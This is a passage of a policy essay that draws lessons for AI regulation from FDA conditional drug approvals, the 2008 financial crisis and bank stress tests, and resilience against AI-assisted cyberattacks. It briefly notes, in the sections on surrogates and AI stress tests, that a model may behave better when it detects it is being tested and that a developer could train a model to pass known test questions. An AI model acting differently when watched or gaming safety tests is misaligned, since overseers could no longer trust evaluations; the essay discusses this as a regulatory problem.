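| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the company a hearing | 10 years 6 months |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The hearing takes place | 11 years 8 months |
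| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval | 12 years 2 months |

The second trial was nearly four times as large as the first and found no effect on newborns' health or on early births. Witten (2023), the official who presided over the hearing, reports in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* that the FDA's outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed the benefit, and that 13 of the 15 said the evidence as a whole did not show that the drug worked.

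The seller, Covis Pharma, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States. Early approval may have contributed to this, because people are less willing to join a trial and risk getting a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug.

Most of the last 30 months were spent waiting for a hearing. The company asked for one within nine days of the proposal, but the FDA took ten months to grant it and another fourteen to hold it, partly because the two sides were disputing documents and procedure. Meanwhile the drug stayed on sale. Because it was ineffective but had only modest side effects, the delay wasted money and gave patients false hope. A twelve-year delay in responding would be far more serious for a product that was killing people.

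### Vioxx and the heart attacks nobody could see

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, went through ordinary approval in 1999. Its case shows why a regulator may need a confirmatory trial even when millions of people are already using a product. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, the drug's main customers, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

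In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 people found that patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it, and Vioxx stayed on the market with a changed label.

The evidence on Vioxx's heart risk came from a trial Merck was running to see whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. About half of the roughly 2,600 participants took a placebo. Over roughly three years, about 3.6% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 2.0% of those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. A doctor with 50 such patients would have expected about two events with the drug and one without it, a difference too small to distinguish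 from chance. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease across the United States.

Rarer injuries are easier to notice. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for certain autoimmune diseases, on condition that its maker run a safety study. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the study had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients by the autumn of 2025, but that the FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug. Individual reports could draw attention to the drug because liver damage is unusual. Depression among chatbot users, like heart attacks among Vioxx users, is too common for incident reports alone to reveal the cause.

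### What changed after 2022

Congress tightened accelerated approval in December 2022, after the FDA had used it to approve Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, even though the agency's own advisers were not persuaded by the evidence. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval.

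Companies seem to be starting their trials earlier. Of the eleven new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten had confirmatory studies under way or complete when they were approved, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*. In January 2026, Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue trial requirements, with a median delay of less than five months. That looks better than the inspector general's count of 35, but the two counts use different units.

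Withdrawals have become more common too. The FDA removed six cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has removed 25 since then, but the increase began before Congress acted. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Part of that fall is an artefact, because drugs approved in 2017 had been on the market for less than ten years when they counted.

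Only three companies have contested a withdrawal. Under the old rules, withdrawing Avastin's breast cancer approval took 11 months from the FDA's proposal, and withdrawing Makena's approval took 30. Under the new rules, the same process took seven months for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. One case isn't enough to tell how much the reform sped up withdrawals, particularly since Avastin's was nearly as quick without it.

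The FDA can withdraw a conditional approval quickly when the company cooperates. Jazz Pharmaceuticals announced on 12 June 2026 that its lung cancer drug Zepzelca had failed its confirmatory trial. Patients on the drug alone survived for a median of 8.7 months, against 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the drug's approval for previously treated small cell lung cancer 110 days later, on 30 September (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). But the drug had been on sale for that use since June 2020, and almost all of the delay was the wait for the trial result.

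The reform does little when the FDA does not want to enforce the condition. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial, and the agency gave it regular approval anyway. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipments. Parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and the agency let shipments resume for children who could still walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues blame some of the controversy on how abruptly the FDA acted. Any product that people rely on will have defenders when a regulator tries to remove it, and a popular AI model would have many more than a rare-disease drug.

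### How to approve early and still get an answer

The clearest lesson is that it helps to have the confirmatory trial running before approval. Drugs whose trials were already running at approval took a median of 3.1 years to reach regular approval or withdrawal, compared with 7.3 years for the others, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Panel to Consider Strategies for Timely Completion*. Requiring an early start may save less than four years, because companies may already start early on the drugs that are easiest to test. The requirement still makes sense, because it is hard to recruit people for a comparison group once everyone can have the product.

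An American accelerated approval also lasts until somebody acts to end it. Confirmatory trials for two lymphoma drugs, Folotyn and Beleodaq, were due to finish in 2030, delays of 21 and 16 years by the count in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*. The European Union's conditional approvals expire after one year unless renewed. If Makena's approval had lapsed after five years without confirmation, the drug would have left the market in 2016, three years before the trial result. But if the drug had worked, patients would have needlessly lost those years of treatment.

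An expiry date also makes the company show that its drug should stay on the market, rather than leaving the regulator to show that it should be withdrawn. Makena had no such date, so the FDA had to build a case for withdrawal while the company went on selling the drug. Buyers can also push companies to produce evidence. When the FDA approved Aduhelm, Medicare decided to cover drugs of that kind only if someone collected more evidence about them, which gave the maker a financial reason to do so.

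The speed of withdrawal matters as well. Hwang and colleagues examined four cancer drug uses that eventually lost their approval, and found that withdrawal came 1 to 47 months after bad results were published, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). A law could suspend sales as soon as the regulator proposes withdrawal and let the company appeal afterwards. This would have ended sales of Makena 30 months earlier. It would also let the regulator do more damage by mistake, so it makes most sense where the possible harm is severe.

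### An AI model is not a pill

Suppose a government gave an AI model a conditional licence. The developer's safety tests would serve as the surrogate and a limited release as the confirmatory trial. The licence would lapse after a year unless the results were good.

Testing after release should in one respect work better for AI than for drugs. A developer can give a new version to a random half of its users and compare the two groups within weeks, as internet companies routinely do with new features. This would suit harms like those of Vioxx, for example if a chatbot made users slightly more depressed, but it would not suit rare misuse. If one user in a million would use the model to attack a power grid, a trial with 10,000 users would have about a 1% chance of including such a user.

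An AI regulator would also have a weaker surrogate to rely on. A model that recognises it is being tested can behave better than it would in use, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring tumours. The FDA's surrogates also predict benefit, whereas an AI regulator would need one that predicts harm. Even in medicine, a surrogate that shows benefit can miss harm. Avastin slowed the growth of breast tumours, but its side effects killed enough patients to help wipe out any gain in survival.

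A drug also stays the same while the FDA waits, as Makena did from 2011 to 2023. AI developers update their models and safeguards constantly, and users connect them to new tools, so a model could be obsolete well before a 3.1-year trial produced results.

It is also harder to withdraw approval for just one use of an AI model. A drug's approval names the disease it is for, so when Zepzelca failed as a second treatment for lung cancer, it kept its approval for another use. A regulator could not as easily withdraw a model's approval for finding software flaws to attack while keeping it for finding flaws to repair. Downloaded copies of a model could also remain in use after its approval was withdrawn. Some Makena was still in circulation when the FDA withdrew its approval, but that supply would run out or expire, while downloaded copies of a model would not.

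Drugs and AI differ most in who takes the risk and how large it can get. A patient with advanced cancer who takes an unproven drug chooses to risk their own life, usually with few alternatives, whereas Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In the Medicare study, a few great successes outweighed many small failures because each failed drug harmed only the people who took it. People who fear frontier AI expect roughly the reverse, with many modest successes and a small chance of one enormous failure. If they are right, a good average record is weak evidence that early approval is wise.

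### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA already has a way to handle medical devices that keep changing. Congress let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a device in the same law that reformed accelerated approval, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

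For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker might promise to release an update only if it misses no more strokes than the approved version on a fixed set of scans. If the maker wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to apply for approval again, because that is a new use.

This works because everyone knows what the software is for. A frontier developer often can't list the changes in advance, since training may produce abilities that nobody planned. Its plan could limit test results instead. For example, the developer could release any update that scores no higher than the approved version on tests of hacking and weapons knowledge, but would need new approval for one that scores higher. Routine updates would then go out quickly, and the regulator could concentrate on the large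 jumps. It would still rely on the tests, and a series of small updates could add up to a new capability that no single comparison revealed.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The best-known proposals borrow more from ordinary drug approval than from accelerated approval. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed FDA-style oversight for the large models that other AI products depend on. Developers would have to pass approval gates, where they would bear the burden of proof, and scrutiny would continue after release. The rule Koh and Sanguanmoo derive from their economic model is closer to accelerated approval, because it raises the cap on development only as the regulator gains confidence.

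Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that a simple copy of FDA approval would fit frontier AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks may spread from one system to others, and many different parties build and deploy a model. They do not rule approval out, and they expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to remove some of these obstacles.

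Even a conditional licence conflicts with Thierer's principle of permissionless innovation. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentration also applies, since a large company can afford a long trial more easily than a small one. The evidence from drugs is mixed, though accelerated approval has helped small biotechnology companies by letting them start earning before the last and most expensive trial is over. A conditional licence might likewise help a small AI developer if the only alternative were full proof before release. But it would add a cost for developers, who need no licence today.

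A conditional licence looks workable for common and measurable harms from models that run only on a developer's own servers, provided the comparison starts before general release. If the developer plans to make a model's weights public, the confirmatory trial would have to come before the weights are published.

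## What did the 2008 financial crisis show about risks nobody was measuring?

In 2008 the danger lay in the connections between financial firms, whereas the FDA examines one drug at a time and knows which company makes it. Regulators had rated many of the financial firms as sound. When American house prices fell, banks and insurers around the world turned out to own or insure the same kinds of mortgage. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and the US government rescued the insurer AIG the next day. About four million American families had lost their homes by the time the official inquiry reported in 2011.

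That inquiry, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, found that officials "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated".

### Where the risk was hidden

Some of the risk was in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Firms negotiated many of them privately, and no central record showed who owed what to whom. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created.

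Banks also put risk into separate legal entities that did not appear on their balance sheets. Such an entity might borrow $10 billion for a few weeks at a time and buy mortgage securities that paid out over many years. If its lenders stopped renewing the loans, the bank behind it often had to provide the money. Until then, the bank's accounts might show little of the $10 billion.

Many firms had made the same bet, and this was the hardest risk to see. Two supervisors who found highly rated mortgage securities at different banks might each reasonably call their bank sound, without noticing that both banks would have to sell the same securities at the same time. The law professor Roberta Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, partly blames regulation, because international rules let banks hold less capital against mortgages than against many other assets,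 which encouraged banks in many countries to buy them.

But some of the danger was visible. The commission thought the crisis was avoidable and listed warnings that officials had ignored, including reports of predatory lending and an unsustainable rise in house prices. It also found that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" and chose not to use it, so better measurement would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on it.

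### How AIG ran out of cash

AIG had about $1 trillion in assets and sold ordinary insurance worldwide. One of its divisions also sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. The buyer paid a regular fee, and AIG agreed to cover the loss if the bond defaulted.

At the end of 2007, swaps sold by AIG covered $527 billion of debt, according to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015). Swaps on $78 billion of securities built from mixed pools of debt, much of it mortgages, made up 15% of that total but produced 98% of the losses AIG reported on its swaps that year.

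AIG's executives expected the insured securities to pay in full eventually. The swaps could ruin the company long before anyone knew whether they were right, because many contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral when the market price of the securities fell far enough. For example, Goldman Sachs could ask for cash once the securities had lost 4% of their value. That threshold applied only while AIG kept a high credit rating, so AIG owed more collateral as soon as it was downgraded.

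| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral AIG had provided | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September, after the downgrade | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |

A second AIG business failed at the same time. It lent out bonds belonging to AIG's life insurance companies, took cash as security and invested much of that cash in mortgage-related assets. On 15 September alone, AIG paid $5.2 billion to borrowers who wanted their cash back. The government stepped in the next day and eventually made $182.3 billion available.

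Outsiders had little chance to foresee this. AIG's annual report for 2006 gave a total for its swaps but no breakdown. By the time the company first told the public about the swaps on mixed debt, in August 2007, investors could do little about them. AIG had reportedly decided to stop selling those swaps about 20 months earlier.

Regulation was also divided. State insurance regulators could not supervise the swaps, even though they resembled insurance, and AIG had been able to choose a weak federal regulator, according to the commission's findings in Insurance Journal (2011). One commissioner, Peter Wallison, dissented, saying the commission never found evidence that unregulated derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). AIG's losses give him some support, since its bond-lending business lost at least $21 billion, close to what it lost on the swaps.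 But both businesses depended on mortgages, and no regulator was adding up their combined risk.

### What Congress built to find hidden risk

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 had many purposes, and several of its parts together form a system for finding hidden risk.

| Part of the system | What it was meant to reveal |
|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main financial regulators | Dangers that fall between regulators or build up across the whole system |
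| Office of Financial Research, which can compel firms to provide data | Connections and shared exposures |
| Trade repositories, which store records of private derivatives | Who owes what to whom |
| Annual stress tests | How much each large bank would lose in the same severe recession |

The council can also place a firm that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. It did this to AIG in 2013 and released the company in 2017.

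The Act pushed many derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect collateral as prices change. This makes it harder for a firm to build up unpaid losses as AIG did. Romano objects that the requirement created new risks for pension funds because of how their collateral was handled. A clearing house also becomes a single point of failure, so it needs close supervision.

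### How a stress test works

A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a recession that has not happened. The 2026 test covered 32 large banks and went roughly as follows:

1. The banks gave the Federal Reserve detailed data on their loans, investments and income.
2. The Federal Reserve wrote a scenario. Unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%.
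3. It used its own models to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters.
4. It calculated each bank's capital ratio, which compares shareholders' money with the bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank with a higher ratio can absorb larger losses.
5. In a normal year, it turns the projected fall in that ratio into a capital requirement. A bank that drops below the requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

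The Federal Reserve (2026) projected total losses of nearly $708 billion. The banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, well above the legal minimum of 4.5%. First Citizens' ratio fell lowest, from 11.2% to 6.7%. The usual formula would add that 4.5-point fall to the 4.5% minimum as a buffer, so the bank would need a ratio of at least 9%. However, the 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer, because the Federal Reserve had frozen the requirements until 2027 while it revised its models.

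The test simulates a recession, so it produces evidence before a failure. A regulator can then make a bank raise capital while it is still profitable and investors are still willing to supply the money. Giving every bank the same scenario also reveals the risks they share. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), for instance, credit cards accounted for $203 billion of the projected losses. For some banks, the test also assumes that their largest trading partner defaults, a possibility AIG's customers should have considered in 2007.

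Nobody has to say how likely the recession is, either. This avoids much of the dispute over probabilities in AI, though someone still has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to prepare for.

### From Lehman to the final rules

Congress took 22 months to pass a law after Lehman failed, and the law left most of the detail to regulators.

| Date | Event | Time since Lehman failed |
|---|---|---|
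| May 2009 | Federal Reserve publishes its first crisis stress test, using powers it already had | 8 months |
| July 2010 | Dodd-Frank becomes law | 22 months |
| July 2015 | Regulators have finished 247 of 390 required rules | 6 years 10 months |
| July 2016 | They have finished 274 | 7 years 10 months |
| November 2021 | Firms begin reporting swaps on individual shares to repositories | 13 years 2 months |

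By 2015, regulators had finalized rules for 63% of the Dodd-Frank Act's rulemaking requirements, according to a count by the law firm Davis Polk cited in InvestmentNews' *Dodd-Frank Act's 5th anniversary*. A year later, they still had not proposed rules for 80 of the requirements, according to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

Counting rules gives minor and vital ones equal weight, and regulators finished some of the most important ones early. Still, the work was delayed, partly because Congress set hundreds of tasks at once with deadlines that agencies could not meet. Romano notes that agencies had missed 104 deadlines by the law's first anniversary. Courts could also strike down a rule if the agency had not analysed its costs properly, as happened to one that had been in preparation for over a decade.

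The first stress test was much faster because the Federal Reserve already had supervisors inside the banks and legal power over them. The Fed found that ten of the 19 banks tested needed to raise a total of about $75 billion. After the Hugging Face attack, no American agency had comparable access to AI developers.

### Did the new system work?

Large American banks are much better protected than they were in early 2009, when their capital ratio was below 6% on a slightly different measure. The ratio has been close to its present level for about a decade. Stress tests explain only part of the improvement, because international capital rules became stricter over the same period. The banks also came through the 2020 pandemic, but that wasn't a clean test, because governments gave households and businesses so much support.

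The failure of Archegos, a private investment firm, was a more embarrassing result. Archegos made huge bets on a few companies' shares through swaps with several banks. The banks held the shares and passed on the gains and losses, so Archegos did not appear as an owner. Each bank could see its own contracts but not how much Archegos had bet elsewhere. When the share prices fell in March 2021, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for collateral. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

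The collapse of Archegos was a smaller version of what happened at AIG, with private contracts, sudden demands for cash and lenders who did not know how much exposure they shared. Dodd-Frank had called for records of such swaps more than ten years earlier, but reporting did not begin until nearly eight months after the collapse. Even complete records might not have prevented the losses, since someone would have had to notice the pattern and warn the banks. The banks did absorb the losses without a public rescue, as stronger capital is meant to allow.

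Unlike the unmeasured risks of 2008, Silicon Valley Bank's main weakness was public before the bank failed in March 2023. The bank had invested customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on one group of bonds, nearly as much as its equity of $16 billion.

On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that day. In 2008, by comparison, depositors took about ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual before it failed.

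In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also itself. Supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming, and when they did find problems, they had the authority to act but did not do enough to get them fixed. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June 2026 when they investigated an alert and let the test continue.

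Congress had also loosened the rules in 2018, raising the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had just over $200 billion. The review, quoted in RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), said the change had left the bank with lower capital and liquidity requirements. It said stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm’s failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. KQED reports that the review also blamed a shift towards less assertive supervision. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes the emphasis on the 2018 law and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises.

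Both explanations can be right, since rising rates caused the losses and weaker rules left less room to absorb them. A stress test might not have helped, because the bank was not due to take its first one until 2024 and the main scenarios of the time assumed low or falling interest rates. The 2026 scenario also had rates falling. A bank can pass such a test every year and still be badly exposed to a rise in rates. The Federal Reserve has experimented with other scenarios, including one in 2024 with rising rates, but did not use them to set capital requirements.

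### Should laws written in a crisis expire?

Romano thinks Dodd-Frank was the wrong kind of law. Legislators feel they must act quickly after a crisis, when they know least about what caused it, so they reach for proposals that were already in circulation. The resulting laws are hard to undo. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one expensive requirement it had imposed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation*, a 2021 law review article, questions whether panic explains major financial laws as well as Romano believes.

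Romano's remedy is a sunset clause of five or six years. Before Congress voted on renewal, independent experts would judge the law by criteria written into it, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more to borrow. She also wants regulators to be able to waive rules and try alternatives on a small scale.

John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, worries that reforms passed after a financial crisis will not last. Because the public is scattered and less organised than the financial industry, reformers have the upper hand only briefly. When attention fades, agencies weaken the rules and Congress eventually cuts them back. Coffee calls systemic risk "a political orphan" because even groups that normally represent investors may prefer easier lending. On this view, mistakes in crisis laws usually get corrected anyway, and adding an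 expiry date to those laws gives the industry another chance to remove the parts that work.

Romano replies that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers are well organised too, and that a public review by Congress is harder to capture than quiet changes by an agency. She adds that Coffee can't easily claim both that agencies fix bad rules and that they give in to industry. But an agency could do both, because companies press for the repeal of both harmful and useful rules.

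Events since then mostly fit Coffee's prediction. Coffee (2018) described stress testing as perhaps the most useful part of Dodd-Frank and noted that Congress had already cut it back. Regulators relaxed a leverage standard for the largest banks in November 2025, and by June 2026 they were preparing to move the thresholds for stricter capital rules, according to *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026). But these changes could also be a sensible correction of excessive rules. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) says the old leverage standard discouraged banks from low-risk activities such as trading government bonds. One bank failure is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

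If an AI law expires by default, it could lapse because legislators did nothing in a year with no recent accidents. One way to respect both arguments would be to let restrictions on AI systems expire unless Congress renews them, but keep duties to report and preserve evidence in force until Congress repeals them. Those reviewing the restrictions would then have evidence to use.

### Shared models as common exposures

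A hospital might buy an AI agent from one company and keep another company's agent as a backup, thinking, as the banks did, that it had spread its risk. If both companies built their products on the same underlying model, a flaw in that model could disable both agents.

Governments could create a counterpart to the trade repository by keeping a register of which models support hospitals, banks, power companies and other essential services. The European Union already requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers, and governments could extend the idea. The register should be simple enough to start quickly, but it would have to list the underlying model as well as the vendor. It would also have to list what the model has permission to do, because a model that drafts letters creates much less exposure than one that controls equipment.

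Romano's point about capital rules also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that licensing only a few developers would expose many products to the same flaw.

### A stress test for AI

Developers' capability tests examine only the model, whereas a stress test would examine what happens to everyone else when something goes wrong. For example, regulators could give large hospitals, banks and power companies the same scenario, in which the developer of a widely used model has to withdraw it overnight. Each would report which services would stop, for how long, and what it would use instead. If several named the same replacement, regulators could check whether its provider had enough computing capacity for all of them.

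In a second scenario, criminals might obtain an agent that finds unknown software flaws as well as the best models do. This would be harder to assess, because the Federal Reserve can base its loss estimates on decades of defaults, and there is no comparable record of attacks by such agents. But an organisation could still learn a good deal by rehearsing a day of work without its main network.

An AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. These tests would avoid that problem when they check equipment such as a hospital's backup generator, but the people running the hospital might still skew the results, for instance by bringing in extra staff on the day. Banks can similarly make their accounts look better before they report, and the commission found that some did so before 2008.

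Regulators using either kind of test have to decide how much to publish. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed disclosing the equations and coefficients in its models and inviting public comment on them. Outsiders can then find mistakes, but a bank can also shift towards risks the model underestimates. An AI developer that knew the exact questions in a safety test could train its model to pass, so it seems better to publish the methods and keep the questions secret.

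The Federal Reserve's board adopted its stress test reforms by 6 votes to 1 in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). One reform averages each bank's results over two years. If a bank's projected fall in capital jumped from 3 points to 7, the average would be 5, so only half of the increase would count in the first year. Averaging gives banks steadier requirements, and the delay may be acceptable when balance sheets change slowly. It would be a poor rule for AI models, whose abilities can change a great deal within a year.

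### Who is the lender of last resort for AI?

In 2008, finance had a remedy that worked within a day. A central bank can create money and lend it to a firm that has run out, whatever caused the shortage. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed in 2023, the government promised to protect all its depositors, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks emergency loans. Such rescues can stop a panic from spreading, but firms that expect one have less reason to be careful.

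AI has no close equivalent to a central bank, which can create money during a crisis. If an agent corrupts a hospital's records, nobody outside the hospital can replace them. A developer may be able to restore an earlier version of a model, and a government can send cybersecurity specialists, but there may be too few of them if hundreds of organisations need help at once. A rival's model could fill a gap only if it lacked the same flaw and already worked with the hospital's systems. Backups, trained staff and spare capacity have to exist before the crisis starts.

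## Can investment in resilience take the place of restrictions on AI?

In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to limits on access partly because a request to a model often looks the same whether its purpose is harmless or criminal. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks an employee into giving up a password. A marketer and a thief can send a model the same request for a persuasive email, so a developer that blocked one would block both. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack later, even if the thief used a different model or none at all.

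### Hardening the steps an attacker still needs

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from an AI capability to serious damage into five stages. A developer creates the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on AI act on development and spread. Adaptation covers the rest, and takes three forms:

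- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, governments can agree to help each other prosecute them.
- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed. The power company can fix flaws in its software and share warnings with other companies.
- Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack. Hospitals can keep backup generators, and engineers can rehearse restarting the grid.

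An example with invented numbers shows how resilience can offset a risk that AI adds. Suppose a biological attack requires someone to design a pathogen, obtain its DNA, produce it and release it, with a 50% chance of success at each step. The attack then succeeds about 6% of the time. If AI makes the design step certain to succeed, the figure doubles to 12.5%. If DNA suppliers then screen their orders well enough to cut the chance of obtaining the DNA to 10%, it falls to 2.5%, which is lower than before AI.

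But if AI also raised the chances of production and release to 90% each, the attack would succeed about 8% of the time, even with the screening. Making one step harder is therefore most useful while AI helps with only some of the others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be true of biological weapons, because an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill.

### Which measures help under any view of AI?

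Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Purpose | Examples | Helps whatever AI becomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on risks, technical experts in government, transparency from developers | Yes |
| Protect against particular dangers | Early warning systems, better defences, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
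| Spread AI and control over it | Open model releases, wide access for defenders, several regulators instead of one | No, it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the measures marked "yes" as "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on them. That seems realistic, since someone who expects an AI takeover has no reason to oppose backup generators. But these measures are compatible with restrictions, and the only measures that conflict with restrictions are those that spread AI. They want governments to be ready to change course on these, which would be hard with open models because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

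### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Narayanan and Kapoor think that better tools for finding software flaws usually favour defenders. Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have for years found flaws on a scale that people could not match. Anyone could download them, but defenders had deeper access to their own systems and could use them more effectively.

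Project Glasswing tests whether this holds for frontier AI. Anthropic started it on 7 April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

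Anthropic also keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws disclosed to projects | Known to be patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

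The share of disclosed flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Between those dates, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic disclosed no more flaws.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the flaws were recent and Anthropic may not hear of every fix. The count also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Well-resourced projects can move quickly. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). But money and staff aren't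 always enough, since even Microsoft was struggling to keep up, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026).

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher and counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. KIberblick compared this with Anthropic's own figures and concluded that the criticism was partly fair and partly based on a misreading. VulnCheck's stronger point is that even wrong reports take up maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

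### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Attackers were combining hacking software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now.

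This supports the case for resilience, since the necessary defences already exist, but it also shows how slowly organisations adopt them. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Glasswing would have done little about a forgotten key, because that is a mistake by the organisation using the software, not a flaw in its code. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

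Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission has published more detailed figures in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), which counts reports of personal data exposed through unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

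The daily rate in October was about five times September's. The commission does not say how many of the attacks involved AI, although Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many did. Some attacks appear twice because a company and its contractor may both report them. The figures are therefore good evidence of a sudden crisis, but weak evidence that AI caused it.

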